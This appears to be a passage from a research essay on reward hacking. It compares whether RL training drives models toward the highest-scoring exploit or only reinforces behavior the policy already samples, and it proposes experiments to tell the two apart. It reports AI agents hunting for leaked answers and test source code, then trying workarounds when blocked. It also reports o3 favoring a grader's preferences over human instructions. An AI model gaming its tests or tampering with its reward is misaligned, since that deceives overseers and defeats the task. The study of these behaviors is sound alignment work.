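Comparing two simple accounts of training gives more definite predictions. In one, more optimization brings policies toward the maximum wherever they start. In the other, training strengthens behavior that the current policy samples, along with behavior that shares parameters with it. Neither Yudkowsky nor TurnTrout has stated either account in this form.

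| What changes | If training approaches the maximum | If training strengthens what it samples |
|---|---|---|
| Training lasts longer | Different starting policies end with the same top-scoring exploit | They can keep different exploits, some with lower scores |
| Each run draws more samples | The best exploit appears earlier than its frequency would suggest | The rarest exploit that training finds becomes rarer roughly in proportion |
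| Models become more capable | Their exploits come closer to the best possible score | Their exploits become more sophisticated, but need not score higher |
| Designers close a loophole | The next-best extreme replaces it | The next most often rewarded behavior replaces it, which may be the intended one |
| A better exploit becomes available after training | The policy soon uses it | The policy ignores it unless it resembles something training rewarded |

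Rogero's best-documented trend is that exploits are growing more sophisticated, but both accounts predict this, so it can't distinguish between them. How often models cheat is little more help, and the results conflict. Rogero reports that Cursor and the benchmark ImpossibleBench generally found more exploitation by more capable models, except for GPT models in Cursor's results and Claude models in ImpossibleBench's. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less exploitation by more capable models. A more capable model can solve more problems honestly and so has fewer occasions to cheat, which means its overall rate of cheating can fall even as its worst exploits become more serious.

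Evidence on longer training is more useful. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure, as the sampling account predicts, but a better exploit that the policy was still producing sometimes overtook it. This suggests that training moves toward the best exploit the policy continues to sample. Repeating the experiment from many starting policies, with runs ten or a hundred times as long, would show how often the runs converge on the same exploit.

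Closing loopholes has given mixed results. The simulated hand came closer to hammering after its designer changed the reward, while Krcah's jumping creatures found another extreme. Rogero describes language-model agents that lost access to leaked answers online and then looked for the source code of the tests. When that was blocked too, they tried workarounds. This looks like the pattern Yudkowsky expected, but much of it happened within single sessions, so it is evidence about how trained models plan, not about where further training would take them. A useful experiment would close one loophole after another during training and record each time whether the model turned to another exploit or to the intended solution.

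TurnTrout has published a prediction with explicit conditions. He expects no system to become a reward optimizer through standard reinforcement learning. A published result would prove him wrong if it met three conditions:

- The system chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70 percent of the time, in varied situations.
- Nobody told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
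- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it, and does not merely complete tasks in unintended ways.

Rogero reports a July 2026 result in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 beliefs about what users, developers and a grading algorithm each preferred, then made the grader's preferences conflict with human instructions. The model strongly favored the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This counts against the view that training leaves models indifferent to how they are scored. As Rogero describes it, the result does not meet TurnTrout's conditions, because obeying a grader's preferences is not tampering with the reward. A model could also meet all three conditions with a simple exploit close to its ordinary behavior, so TurnTrout's prediction is more about motives than distance.

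Yudkowsky's context disaster suggests a more direct test of distance. Experimenters could train a model while a high-scoring exploit is impossible, then make it possible and watch what the model does before it receives any further reward. A model that plans for the highest score should use the exploit soon after discovering it, while one that repeats rewarded habits should mostly carry on as before. Yudelson and Ivanov's models fell somewhere in between, using some new exploits on unfamiliar tasks but missing others.

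Another test would put two exploits in the same task, a common one that scores 0.8 and a much better-hidden one that scores 1. Suppose the starting policy produces the hidden exploit about once in a million answers and partial progress earns nothing. If that probability stays constant, the chance of sampling the exploit in a run of 100,000 answers is just under 10 percent. Three independent runs would all find it by luck in only about one of every 1,200 sets of three runs, so luck would be a poor explanation if all three did. Saved copies of the policy could then show whether the exploit had become more likely before the model first used it. A steady rise would suggest that shared parameters had made it more likely. If there was no earlier rise and the model reasoned in writing about the scorer before first using the exploit, that would be evidence that the model had searched for it. Repeating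 the test on more capable models would show whether their searches find rarer exploits.
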